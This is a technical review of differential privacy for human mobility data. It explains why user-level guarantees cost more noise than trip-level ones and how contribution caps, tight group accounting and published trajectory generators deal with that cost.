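*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from this rule in comparing ways to give language models user-level privacy.

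The second term soon becomes meaningless, for instance with a trip-level guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 (one divided by the number of trips in the example).

| Trips in the group | ε for the group | δ for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.000086 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.9 |

A δ of one or more allows any output, because no probability exceeds one. The converted guarantee therefore gives no protection to users with 15 or more trips. Starting from a δ ten thousand times smaller only raises this limit to 24 trips. For a user with 100 trips, the trip-level δ would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to keep the converted δ below one.

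A smaller ε helps much more. At a trip-level ε of 0.01, a user with 100 trips has a user-level ε of 1, and δ grows only 171-fold, to 0.00017. That is still above the usual limit of one divided by the number of users, which is 0.0001 here. An agency that wants a user-level guarantee therefore has to choose δ at the user level from the start.

### When conversion wastes noise

With Gaussian noise, a direct analysis avoids the growth in δ. If one record can move the result by at most Δf, then k records can move it by at most kΔf. Multiplying the noise's standard deviation by k restores the original ratio of change to noise, so the group gets the same ε and δ that one record had before.

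Suppose the agency wants a user-level ε of 0.5 and δ of 0.000001 for users with 100 trips. The simple Gaussian formula, applied directly to the user, requires noise of about 1,060 times the sensitivity for one trip. Converting a trip-level guarantee to this user-level one requires starting with ε = 0.005 and δ = 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, for which the same formula gives noise of about 1,230 times that sensitivity. This is 16% more noise for the same user-level protection.

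The loss from conversion can be far larger when one user's records overlap in their effect on the result. Suppose the agency publishes only the number of different people who visited the cell with the hospital. Removing one point changes this number by at most one, and so does removing a user with 5,000 points. Laplace noise of scale 1 therefore gives ε = 1 at both levels, but converting the point-level guarantee would give a user-level ε of 5,000.

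The generic conversion is loose in such cases because it must hold for every mechanism with the same record-level ε and δ, including much worse ones. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) makes a similar point about private training. A mechanism satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and the conversion uses only one of them.

### Groups in private training

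DP-SGD is the standard method for training a neural network with differential privacy. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which describes how changing the network's weights would change the error on that example. It clips every gradient to a maximum length, adds them up and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Choosing batches at random strengthens the privacy guarantee because a given example is absent from most of them, an effect called amplification by subsampling.

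The same random choice rarely puts two members of a group in the same batch. Ganesh considers 2,000 steps in which each example has a 1% chance of entering the batch. For a group of nine examples, none is in the batch in about 91% of steps, one is in 8%, and two or more are in 0.3%. The group's largest possible effect on a step is therefore the clipping length times the number of its members in the batch, which follows a binomial distribution.

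For each step, Ganesh's method compares noise centred on zero, which is the distribution without the group, with noise centred on the random number of group members in the batch. It then combines the privacy losses of all steps numerically. The result is tight if the attacker sees the network after every step, meaning that some training problem has exactly this privacy loss. The method uses the mixture-of-Gaussians mechanism from *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023), which already proposed it for groups.

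The direct calculation gives a much smaller ε than generic conversion. With noise as wide as the clipping length and a target δ of 0.000001, the conversion in a widely used software library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more examples. This was a numerical failure, not a real loss of all privacy, because the conversion needs a guarantee for one example at a δ too small for the program to handle reliably. The direct calculation gave a finite ε for nine examples, close to nine times the ε for one. Its ε grew almost linearly with group size, even where it reached about 50, while the converted values grew exponentially.

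The noise required also depends on how batches are sampled. If every batch has a fixed size, each group member that enters it displaces another example, so its possible effect doubles. With fixed-size batches, Ganesh needed twice as much noise as with independent sampling to get nearly the same group-level ε.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, apply the tight calculation to users who contribute up to a fixed number of examples. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, write that earlier work had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via $b$-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) covers a more complicated form of training, which correlates the noise between steps. It estimates the user-level guarantee by simulation, comparing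 training on a user's examples with training that replaces each example's gradient with zero.

Better accounting removes the exponential penalty but leaves the roughly linear one. A user with 100 training trips still has a much larger ε than a single trip unless the noise increases. Charles and colleagues conjecture that, for a user with K examples, sampling each example independently never needs more than K times the noise multiplier (the noise relative to the clipping length) that is enough when the user's examples always enter the batch together. Their numerical results agree, and they prove a weaker version for a related measure of privacy. The reason is that independent sampling seldom puts all K examples in the same batch, whereas sampling by user includes either all of them or none.

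The alternative is to sample users, average each user's gradients and clip the average, which makes the user the record and requires no conversion. Chua and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Enron emails, treating each sender as a user. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. At a user-level ε of 1, perplexity was 33.50 with group accounting and 33.36 with user sampling. At an ε of 8, it was 28.51 and 28.32. Group accounting used the tight calculation here, so these small gaps don't include the extra noise that generic conversion would require. The results are for text, and trajectory generators may behave differently.

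Both teams calculated ε as if they had drawn each batch independently, but their experiments took batches from shuffled data. Charles and colleagues warn that shuffling can give worse privacy and that nobody should report such figures as guarantees for sensitive data. The comparison between methods is still informative because both used the same simplifying assumption.

### What offsets the cost

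Adding users reduces the noise relative to the mean count, because the count grows while the noise needed to hide one user stays the same. With 100,000 users instead of 10,000, the mean count on the coarse grid rises to 200,000, and the user-level noise falls from 35% of the mean to 3.5%. It would take a million users to reach the 0.35% that trip-level privacy achieves with 10,000.

Recording the same people for longer does not reduce the relative noise under user-level privacy. If every user made 200 trips instead of 100, the counts would double, but so would the noise required for user-level privacy. At trip level, the noise would stay the same, so its share of the mean count would halve. A dataset can therefore be large enough for trip-level privacy but far too small for user-level privacy.

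*Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* (2022) compares the two levels on GeoLife, data from a Madrid travel survey, and the output of a Berlin traffic simulation. The study counted trip starts and ends in each map cell and added Laplace noise to the counts at ε = 1. It measured error as the average distance each visit would have to move to turn the real map into the noisy one.

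| Dataset | Users | Most trips by one user | Mean visits per cell | Trip-level error | User-level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLife | 182 | 2,153 | about 35 | 354 m | 17,142 m |
| Madrid | 75,208 | 20 | about 350 | 19 m | 202 m |
| Berlin | 378,759 | 16 | about 7,000 | 1.2 m | 10 m |

The most active user determines how much noise user-level privacy requires for the whole dataset. In GeoLife, that user could change the counts by 2 × 2,153 = 4,306, so the noise had a standard deviation of about 6,100, while cells averaged 35 visits. User-level privacy was feasible for Berlin because the dataset had many users and none made more than 16 trips.

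Coarser outputs also help, but they help more if the agency merges cells before adding noise. If it adds user-level noise to the 250,000 small cells and then merges them into 2,500 large ones, each large cell contains the noise of a hundred small ones. The standard deviation is then about 71,000, ten times as much as if the agency had counted the large cells directly. Coarser time intervals help too, since splitting the coarse map into 24 hourly maps raises the user-level noise from 35% of the mean to about 850%.

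Noise has an even greater effect on counts of movements between cells, which a generator of whole trips needs. The 2,500 cells form 6.25 million ordered pairs, so the 49 million recorded steps from one point to the next average fewer than eight per pair. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is nearly nine times this mean at trip level and nearly 900 times at user level. If people always stayed in a cell or moved to one of its eight neighbours, the table could be limited to those steps, and the noise would be about 3% of the mean at trip level and 320% at user level. The 2022 study found the same weakness in its counts of trips between pairs of cells. On an error scale from 0 to 2, Berlin scored 0.60 at trip level and 1.44 at user level, and Madrid scored 1.78 and 1.96.

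Finally, the agency can choose statistics to which each user contributes only once. A histogram of trips per person has a user-level sensitivity of 1, because each person is counted in only one bar. With ten bars and 10,000 users, the noise at a user-level ε of 1 is about 0.14% of the average count per bar. In the 2022 study, the error in typical travel distance was the same at both levels for Madrid and Berlin.

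The benefit comes from having few bars and from a sensitivity that does not depend on how active people are. If each user were counted once, at home, on the 2,500-cell grid, each cell would hold four people on average and the noise would be 35%, no better than counting all their points. For the histogram of trips, the larger unit even needs less noise. Removing a user lowers one bar by one, so the sensitivity is 1. Removing a single trip moves the user to the next bar, which changes two bars by one each, so the sensitivity is 2.

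## How much can limits on each person's data reduce the cost?

User-level noise depends on the largest number of trips one person could contribute, and an agency can lower that number with a contribution bound. It chooses a cap M, keeps at most M randomly chosen trips from each user and sets the noise for a user with M trips. The guarantee still covers everything a user contributed, because the discarded trips have no effect on the output.

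In the hypothetical city, where 10,000 users each recorded 100 trips of 50 points, user-level noise at ε = 1 was 35% of the mean count on the coarse grid. Capping each user at ten trips reduces the noise scale from 5,000 to 500 and the mean count from 20,000 to 2,000, so the noise is still 35% of the mean. When everyone contributes equally, a cap reduces the counts and the Laplace noise in the same proportion, and the smaller sample adds a little error.

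Limits on each person's data help when some people contribute much more than others. Suppose ten of the 10,000 users are couriers with 2,000 trips each. They supply only 2% of the data, but hiding any one of them requires a noise scale of 2,000 × 50 = 100,000.

| Cap (trips per user) | Points discarded | Expected noise, summed over all cells | Noise as share of mean count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 250 million | 694% |
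| 100 | 0.95 million (1.9%) | 12.5 million | 35% |
| 10 | 46 million (90%) | 1.25 million | 35% |

Capping each person's data at 100 points cuts the noise by a factor of 20. Even if every discarded point counts as an error, the total error falls from 250 million to about 13.5 million. Lowering the cap to ten discards most of the data without reducing the relative noise.

The agency could also keep all of a courier's trips and count each as a twentieth of a trip. This gives the same sensitivity as sampling, but the table preserves the true proportions of the courier's trips.

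### Bias against noise

A low cap biases the counts against active users, while a high one requires more noise. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) derives the best compromise for a single sum. Raising the cap by one record adds 1/ε to the expected noise and recovers one record from every user still above the cap. This reduces the combined error as long as more than 1/ε users are above the cap, so the cap should equal roughly the (1/ε)-th largest contribution, however far the top users exceed it. The resulting error is at most twice that of the best possible cap.

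In the city with couriers, the rule sets the cap for the total number of points at the largest contribution when ε = 1. Keeping everything gives an expected error of 100,000 points, while a cap of 100 trips loses 950,000 points. At ε = 0.1, both caps give an error of one million, and at smaller values the cap of 100 is better. Amin and colleagues also found that the best cap depends on ε, using 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. Capping at the median or the 95th percentile worked well for one value of ε and badly for others.

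A map needs a lower cap than a total because noise is added to every cell. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) extends the rule to d counts by setting the cap at about the (d/ε)-th largest contribution. The result is again within a factor of two of the best cap, and it makes no assumption about how much data each user has or how similar users are. On the coarse grid at ε = 1, the rule sets the cap at 100 trips, the number made by the 2,500th most active user.

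On the fine grid of 250,000 cells, the rule points to a user beyond the 10,000 in the dataset, so the best cap is zero. Each trip added to the cap recovers at most 0.5 million points but adds 12.5 million points of expected noise, so an empty map would have a smaller total error than any noisy one.

Both rules count each lost record as an error, which suits a published total better than a generator. A generator that places synthetic points in proportion to the counts can lose 90% of the data without harm if the shares stay the same. But a cap changes the shares when active users move differently from others. In the example, a cap of 100 reduces the couriers' share of all trips from 2% to 0.1%, so delivery routes would nearly disappear from the synthetic data.

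Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training predictive models. If all users' data follow the same distribution, the bias disappears, however low the cap. If the distributions differ and some users keep supplying a fixed share of the dataset as it grows, no cap in the analysis removes both bias and noise, even with unlimited data. Amin and colleagues suspect that this error is unavoidable, but leave open whether another way of preparing the data could avoid it.

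### What the cap can reveal

An obvious choice for M is the largest number of trips that any user in the data has made. This keeps every trip, but makes the noise level depend on one person. Suppose there is only one courier. The noise scale is 100,000 with the courier in the data and 5,000 without. At the larger scale, about 17 of the 2,500 counts will be off by more than 500,000, while errors of that size practically never occur at the smaller scale. A published count of 500,000 in an empty cell is about 10⁴⁰ times as likely with the courier as without, although the agency meant to provide ε = 1.

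The agency therefore has to take the cap from outside the data or use part of its privacy budget to choose it. An earlier travel survey might show how many trips people usually make in a week. Otherwise, private algorithms can estimate the required rank. Liu and colleagues report that this needs only a small addition to the budget, and that their method for Gaussian noise works best when each user appears in only a few of the counts. Mobility data fit this condition because most people visit only a small part of a city.

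Capping also requires the agency to know which records belong to the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that this conflicts with the principle of collecting as little personal information as possible, because the agency has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete.

### Caps on three mobility datasets

*Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy* also tested caps on three datasets. When every trip was kept, the error in the map of visits at ε = 1 was 48 times as high under user-level privacy as under trip-level privacy for GeoLife, 11 times as high for Madrid and 8 times as high for Berlin.

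The datasets differ greatly in how evenly people contribute. GeoLife collected data over five years, and its 182 participants chose when to switch on their GPS recorders. Nine of them recorded almost half of the 18,670 trips, while half of the participants recorded 27 or fewer each. The Madrid survey asked each participant about one weekday, and the Berlin simulation covers one typical working day.

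The study tried up to seven caps on trips per user for each dataset: one trip, the largest number of trips by any user, and the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of trips per user. It drew each user's trips at random and repeated every combination of cap and ε ten times. The map error is again the average distance each visit would have to move. It depends on shares of visits, so it does not measure any loss in the total number of visits.

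| Dataset | Median trips per user | Error with one trip each, no noise | Error with all trips, ε = 1 | Effect of raising the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLife | 27.5 | 2,290 m | 17,142 m | at ε = 10, error rises with any cap above 1 |
| Madrid | 2 | 200 m | 202 m | at ε = 1, error rises beyond a cap of 5 |
| Berlin | 4 | about 60 m | 10 m | at ε = 0.1, error rises beyond a cap of 6 |

For Madrid, keeping only one trip per person without adding noise distorts the map as much as keeping all trips and adding enough noise to protect 20 per person, so the best cap is between 1 and 20 trips. Berlin has so many users that a strict cap only makes the map worse at ε = 1, but a cap becomes worthwhile there under a stronger guarantee (a smaller ε).

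At strong privacy levels, no cap on each user's data makes the GeoLife counts accurate enough to be useful. Even a cap of one trip per user leaves at most 364 visits across 962 cells, and at ε = 1 the standard deviation of the noise is still more than seven times the mean count. The rule from Liu and colleagues predicts this failure, because it depends on the 962nd most active user and GeoLife has only 182 users.

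Capping at the 90th percentile gave the lowest errors in most settings, except where ε was so high that noise hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues' rule would set a looser cap, which at ε = 1 would affect only about the top 1.7% of users in Madrid and the top 0.1% in Berlin. One likely reason for the difference is that their rule penalises the loss of totals, which the map error does not measure. The caps in the experiment also came from the datasets themselves, so the stated ε does not include the privacy loss from choosing them.

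The best cap also depended on the statistic. For the total number of trips, a cap of one trip per person gave errors of 66% to 100%, mostly from discarded data. GeoLife was an exception at ε = 0.1, where raising the cap from 215 to 2,153 trips increased the error from 32% to 103%.

For trips between pairs of places, a cap of four without noise gave an error of 17% for Madrid and 19% for Berlin, on a scale that runs to 200%. With noise, the error fell below 100% only with an ε of at least 10, even for Berlin. The cap had preserved the pattern, but the noise obscured it because the counts were so small.

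The study measured published statistics and did not generate synthetic trips. Its findings on noise also apply to generators that start from the same tables, because sampling new trips from a noisy table cannot recover information lost to the noise. A map of visits can stay accurate under a strict cap on each person's data, since people return to a few places and a handful of trips covers most of them. Results for pairs of places were much weaker, which suggests that any generator that has to learn where trips go may also do worse.

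Other parts of the experiment do not transfer directly to trajectory generators. It used only the start and end of each trip. A generator of full paths also has to cap the number of points per trip, which distorts long trips by cutting them off. Choosing trips at random can keep a morning commute but drop the journey home, which matters if the generator is to produce whole days. The study also applied the full ε to each statistic separately, whereas a generator that combines several tables has to divide ε among them, which adds more noise to each table.

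### Does Google's guarantee cover a person or a day?

The user-level results for Madrid and Berlin protect only one day per person, because the data contain at most one day for each person. Google's COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports showed how visits to places such as shops, parks and workplaces changed during the pandemic, and they kept adding new days of data from the same people.

*Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google counted the users who visited each of seven categories of public place each day, by country, by state or similar region, and by county or similar area. At each of these three levels, a user could contribute to at most four combinations of category and area per day, and Google dropped any others at random. The cap discarded little data because 99% of users in US counties averaged three combinations or fewer.

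Each count had Laplace noise with an ε of 0.11 for countries, 0.11 for states and 0.22 for counties. A visit can be counted once at each level, so the total ε is 0.44 for a visit and 4 × 0.44 = 1.76 for a day of visits to public places. Separate statistics on time at home and attendance at work add 0.44 each. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, gives a total of 2.64, with one user's day as the unit of privacy.

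The guarantee therefore covers one day of a person's data, which is event-level privacy if the time step is a day and each record is one user's day. The calculation in the first version of Google's document limits only what a user contributes in one day, although the document defines neighbouring datasets as differing in a single user, which suggests user-level privacy. If the daily values of ε are added up, the total for someone who appears every day could reach 79 after 30 days and 964 after a year.

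Protecting a whole year at the same total ε would require 365 times as much noise. The standard deviation of the noise for a county would rise from 6.4 to about 2,350 visitors, which would be tolerable for a large city but not for a rural area. Google's release was much coarser than a typical trajectory dataset because it left out areas smaller than 3 km² and noisy counts below 100. Finding one person's routine in it would therefore be far harder than the formal bound of 964 would imply.

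Limiting how much a person adds to each count does not limit their total contribution across counts. In an earlier release, Google counted how many users travelled between each pair of areas in a week and added noise for an ε of 0.66. Each user counted only once per pair but could appear in any number of pairs. The researchers who received the data wrote that an attacker trying to tell whether someone was in the data could improve on a random guess by at most about 16%.

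Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, objected that this holds only for people with a single trip. Assuming at most 70 different trips a week, they calculated an ε of 46.2 for one week and 2,402.4 for the year of data. In their simulation, an attacker who knew everyone else's records could be 95.4% certain that one of the three researchers, who had made 32 different trips in a week, was in the data.

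Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) replied that their guarantee protected whether a user went from one given area to another in a given week, and conceded that they should have been more specific. They also called the attack unrealistic and noted that the areas of about 1.3 km² would merge some of the 32 trips. Both objections are reasonable, but the published figure is still not a user-level guarantee.

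Google has since extended the protected unit to a week. *Releasing Large-Scale Human Mobility Histograms with Differential Privacy* (Bian, Cheu et al., 2024) describes weekly statistics on trips, distances and durations in about 50,000 regions, with an ε of about 2 for everything a user contributes in a week. A single cap suits these data poorly because one flight can cover more kilometres than years of walking. The method therefore divides each quantity by its 95th percentile for that means of transport before capping the user's total. At ε = 2, the error in trip counts was 2.8%, compared with 19.5% for a single cap without this scaling and 9.1% for separate caps that split the privacy budget. The researchers used a comparable dataset to choose the caps and test the methods. Over a year, the weekly guarantees add up to an ε of about 104.

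### When more records per person help

Recording everyone for twice as long does not lower the relative noise in capped counts. Other methods can, in theory, benefit from the extra data. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that for several learning tasks the error due to privacy falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of records per user. Its main analysis assumes that all users' records are independent draws from the same distribution.

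Suppose that an agency wants to know what share of all points lies in the harbour district, and that the true share is 20%. If a user has m independent points, the share among that user's own points has a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / m),

which is 0.04 for 100 points and 0.02 for 400. The users' shares therefore cluster more tightly as m grows. A private algorithm can first find a short interval that contains nearly all of them, move any outliers to its edge and then average. One user can shift the average by no more than the width of the interval divided by the number of users n. Four times as many points per user halve the width, and with it the noise. Standard Laplace noise has to allow for any share from 0 to 1, so it stays the same however large m is.

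*User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extends this saving to almost any learning task. Under group privacy, the privacy loss from replacing m records can be m times the ε for one record. If the records are drawn independently, their effects partly cancel, and the loss is usually closer to √m times ε. The method privately tests whether the dataset is close to one where the loss would be larger, and returns no result if it is. The privacy guarantee therefore holds for any data, and only the accuracy depends on the records being independent. But the method is computationally inefficient, so for now it mainly shows what is possible.

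For learning how often each of k places occurs, the number of users required is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

n ≈ k / (εα√m) + k / (α²m),

where α is the permitted error, measured as the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of places). The first term is the cost of privacy and the second is the ordinary cost of learning from a sample. With 100 records per user instead of one, the first falls tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

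Habitual movement violates the assumption in two ways. First, a person's records are not independent, since eight hourly points from one night at home reveal little more than a single point. Second, people don't share a distribution. As the agency collects more nights, Ben's share of nights at Mill Lane settles near 100% and Ana's near zero. No short interval can contain both shares, so the noise has to be scaled to nearly the full range.

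Levy and colleagues allow users to differ slightly, provided that every user's distribution is within a small total variation distance of a common one. Location data can fail this condition just because people live in different homes. If Ana and Ben each spend half their time at home and never visit the other's home, their distributions are at least 0.5 apart, so any common distribution is at least 0.25 away from one of them. When users can differ arbitrarily, Levy and colleagues find no gain from more records per person and recommend recruiting more users instead.

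The habits that rule out the √m saving also explain why strict caps degraded the maps of Madrid and Berlin so little. A few trips are enough to show where someone usually goes, so further trips add little information. The saving may be easier to obtain for quantities that vary less between people, such as the driving time on a particular road at eight in the morning.

Unequal amounts of data per user reduce the gain further. Levy and colleagues can replace m with the median number of records per user. In GeoLife, the median is 27.5 trips and the mean is about 103, so even if the other assumptions held, the gain would be about fivefold instead of tenfold.

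Theory that allows for differences between users mostly concerns simple statistics. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) finds how to limit the number of records, their values or both to minimise the worst-case error when estimating a mean, without assuming anything about how the data arose. In experiments, the method also did much better than an established strategy on independent draws from one distribution.

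Less is known for local privacy, where users add noise to their data before it leaves their devices. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025), which studies how to test whether all outcomes are equally likely, calls it "not at all obvious" how to handle users with different numbers of records.

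## Which unit do generators built from noisy counts protect?

Most generators of synthetic trips avoid the problem of users contributing different numbers of trips by treating every trip as a separate record. The oldest kind summarises the real trips in tables of counts, adds noise to the counts and draws synthetic trips at random from the noisy tables. The designers set the noise according to the sensitivity, i.e. how much they assume one unit could change each table. Their choice of a trip or a person as that unit determines which one the generator protects.

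### Prefix trees

Chen, Fung and Desai (2011), in *Differentially Private Trajectory Data Publication*, developed such a generator for Montreal's public transit agency, whose smart cards record an ordered list of stations for each passenger. The generator arranges these lists in a prefix tree, which groups trajectories that begin with the same stations. Each first-level node stores the number of trajectories that start at a particular station, each second-level node stores the number that share a particular first two stations, and so on down to a chosen height h.

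A trajectory belongs to at most one node per level, so it changes at most one count at each level. Each level gets an equal share of the budget, ε/h, so the generator adds Laplace noise of scale h/ε to every count. The generator extends a branch only if its noisy count is at least twice the standard deviation of the noise.

The tree must be able to include paths that nobody took, because otherwise anyone reading the output would know that somebody had taken each path in it. With 1,000 stations and up to 20 stops there are about 10⁶⁰ possible trajectories, too many to list. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only the children of nodes already in the tree, and draw at random how many of the empty children pass the threshold. Each empty child passes with a probability of exp(−2√2)/2, or about 3%, so a node with 1,000 possible children gains up to about 30 false ones on average. A final adjustment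 ensures that no node has fewer trajectories than its children combined.

A tree of height 3 built on the table's sixteen points adds noise of scale 3/ε to each count. Trip A1 adds one to a count on each level, a total change of 3, so its privacy loss is at most ε. Ana's three trips add three on the first level, three on the second and one on the third, a total change of 7, so their combined privacy loss is up to 7ε/3. For a user with m trips that all reach the bottom of the tree, the loss can be mε, and user-level privacy at ε would require m times the noise.

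Chen and colleagues avoid this extra noise by defining a trajectory as one record owner's whole movement history, which makes trajectory-level and user-level privacy the same. The tree keeps only the first h stations of that history, so a small h strictly limits each person's contribution but discards the later part of their record.

### PrivTrace, step by step

Few people share the same ten successive stops, so counts of long paths are low. *PrivTrace* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead counts short steps and joins them into trips of any length. Its neighbouring datasets differ by one trajectory, so every ε it reports is at trajectory level.

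PrivTrace first lays a uniform grid over the map and counts the trajectories that pass through each cell. One trajectory could cross any number of cells, which would make the sensitivity infinite. PrivTrace therefore divides each trajectory's contribution by its number of cell visits, so a trip through two cells adds 1/2 to each and the sensitivity is 1. After adding Laplace noise, it splits the busiest cells into smaller ones. The split depends on the noisy counts and public population figures, so it uses no further privacy budget.

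The final cells become the states of two Markov models, which predict the next cell from the most recent ones. The first-order model uses only the current cell and needs a count for every pair of successive cells. The second-order model also uses the previous cell and needs a count for every triple. With 300 cells, there are 90,000 pairs and 27 million triples. Wang and colleagues don't use a third-order model because its table would take about 30 gigabytes and contain even more noise. Each trip also has an artificial start and end, so the counts record where trips begin and finish. Dividing each trip's counts by its length again limits the sensitivity of each table to 1.

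Noise makes some counts negative. PrivTrace sets these to zero and subtracts the total this adds from the positive counts, starting with the smallest, so that (−5, 1, 7) becomes (0, 0, 3).

Dividing by length has a side effect: the start of a long trip counts for less than the start of a short one. To correct this, PrivTrace assumes that people take the shortest path. If tᵢⱼ trips go from cell i to cell j and the shortest path has length lᵢⱼ, the noisy weight of all starts in cell i should be close to

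Σⱼ tᵢⱼ / lᵢⱼ.

The same holds for the ends in each cell, and an optimiser finds the non-negative values of tᵢⱼ that fit best.

Each synthetic trip is a random walk that begins in a cell drawn from these estimates. If the noisy counts of steps out of the current cell have a small total, PrivTrace uses the first-order model, because noise distorts the even smaller counts of triples more. It does the same if one next cell is at least five times as common as any other. Otherwise, it uses the second-order model. PrivTrace stops the walk when it draws the artificial end, then replaces each cell with a random point inside it.

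Only the three noisy tables use the sensitivity. If a user could have m trips, each table's sensitivity would be m instead of 1, as this comparison for a total ε of 1 shows.

| Table | Share of ε | Noise scale for one trip | Noise scale for a user with 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to cells | 20% | 5 | 500 |
| Pairs of cells | 40% | 2.5 | 250 |
| Triples of cells | 40% | 2.5 | 250 |

The agency could instead divide each trip's contribution by the number of trips the user made. This would keep the noise at its trip-level scale but give each user a total weight of 1. GeoLife, one of the test datasets, has 17,621 trips in this version but only 182 users. PrivTrace starts with 36 cells for these data, which form 1,296 pairs. The average pair has a weight of up to 13.6 at trip level, well above the noise scale of 2.5, but would have a weight of only 0.14 if each user had a total weight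 of 1.

Another test used 200,000 trips from a dataset of 442 taxis in Porto, or about 450 trips per taxi. A passenger who took one of these trips has a guarantee of ε = 1, which can protect them well, but a driver with the average number of trips has only the group bound of ε ≈ 450, which offers almost no formal protection.

### One trajectory per user

Wang and Kankanhalli (2024), in *DPTraj-PM*, combine a prefix tree for the first few cells of a trip with a Markov model for the rest. Their neighbouring datasets differ by one trajectory. They assume that each user contributes only one trajectory, and so conclude that the method guarantees user-level privacy.

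The conclusion follows if the data satisfy the assumption, which an agency could ensure by keeping one random trip per user before fitting the model. Wang and Kankanhalli use taxi data in their own comparison, and in a taxi dataset this step would discard nearly all the trips. The full Porto dataset, for example, would shrink from 1.7 million trips to 442.

The assumption that each person contributes only one trajectory is widespread. *Generative Models for Synthetic Urban Mobility Data* (Kapp, Hansmeyer and Mihaljević, 2023) reviews 51 publications found by March 2023. Of these, 43 mention privacy as a reason for synthesising data, but only two handle user-level privacy for people with several trajectories: a neural generator by Yu and a model of phone users from 2013. The other publications with differential-privacy guarantees provide user-level privacy only if everyone contributes a single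 trajectory.

Only about half of the 51 publications include any formal guarantee or privacy test, so two out of 51 is not a failure rate among private generators. The omission is still serious because eleven of the publications used the Porto taxi dataset and many used GeoLife. Kapp and colleagues consider the assumption more plausible for sequences of stays, where one trajectory may describe a person's whole day or week, than for recorded routes.

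Newer work on transition counts states the condition more openly. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) defines user-level privacy for datasets in which each user contributes one entire trajectory of T steps. The simplest method it considers adds Laplace noise with sensitivity T to the counts. It also presents a better estimator with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for which the required number of users is, up to logarithmic factors,

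N ≈ S / (πTα²) + S^(3/2) / (εα√(πT)) + 1/ε,

where S is the number of places, π is the long-run share of time spent in the least visited place, and α is the permitted error. The middle term is the main cost of privacy, and it halves when trajectories are four times as long. This is the same kind of saving that Levy and colleagues found for repeated records, and it has a similar weakness: all users must follow the same transition probabilities. People who return to different homes do not. The work provides an estimator rather than a trajectory generator, though a generator could sample from its noisy table.

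*Differentially Private Data-Driven Markov Chain Modeling* (2026) also starts from transition counts in user data and privatizes each row of the transition table separately. As with hourly tables, a single transition affects only one row but a trip can affect several, so the privacy losses of a trip that leaves ten different places add up over ten rows.

### A model in which each user counts once

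*DP-WHERE* (Mir, Isaacman and colleagues, 2013) presents a model designed for records of phone calls and text messages. It defines neighbouring datasets as differing in the records of one user, who may have made any number of calls. The data contained over a billion records from more than 250,000 phones around New York across 91 days.

The model builds synthetic users from six sets of statistics, each with its own share of ε, and does not copy anyone's path. For each user, it draws a home, then a commuting distance for that area and a workplace at that distance. Next, it draws how many calls the user makes each day and at what times, and assigns each call to home or work according to how busy the two places are at that hour.

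| Statistic | Most that one user can change |
|---|---|
| Homes per cell | 2 |
| Workplaces per cell | 2 |
| Commuting distances by home area | 2 |
| Users by mean and spread of daily calls | 2 |
| Daily calling patterns, in two groups | 2 for the sum of patterns, 1 for the group size |
| Calls per cell, for each hour of the day | 120 × 91 = 10,920 |

Someone with ten thousand calls still has one home and one daily calling pattern, so the first five statistics have low sensitivity at user level. It is usually 2, because changing a user's records can move them from one cell to another. Only the last statistic's sensitivity grows with the number of calls. To limit it, Mir and colleagues remove everyone who makes more than 120 calls in an hour, most of whom are probably automatic diallers.

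The model generated 10,000 synthetic users for 30 days, with a total ε between 0.13 and 0.33 covering everything a person did in the 91 days. Without noise, its maps of where people were had an average error of just over three miles. Noise changed this error by 0.17 to 2.2 miles. The median distance between the two points farthest apart in a user's day was 3.2 miles in the real data, 2.3 miles in the synthetic data without noise, and 1.9 miles at ε = 0.23.

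These results are surprisingly good for such a strong guarantee, and they are hard to reconcile with the stated noise. With ε = 0.01 for the map of homes, Laplace noise has a scale of 200 people in each of four million cells, while the real data have about one person for every 16 cells. The algorithm adds the cells into a running total, whose noise reaches a standard deviation of about 570,000, more than twice the number of users. Yet Mir and colleagues report that the private curve was very close to the original, even at much smaller values of ε, so the experiments may have used less noise than the proof requires. The design shows well how to choose statistics with a low user-level sensitivity, but the accuracy figures need replication.

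### When the proof or the program fails

A generator's stated privacy unit can't be relied on if the privacy proof is wrong. In their 2023 review, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues found errors in published proofs for trajectory mechanisms. Such an error can remove the guarantee entirely, for points and trips as well as for users.

Wang and Kankanhalli describe one weakness of this kind in a method by Hua and co-authors, which merges nearby locations at random but publishes the exact centre of each merged group. The centre is an average of real points, so adding one trajectory can move it to a position that was impossible before. Differential privacy with a finite ε requires that any output possible with one dataset also be possible with its neighbour.

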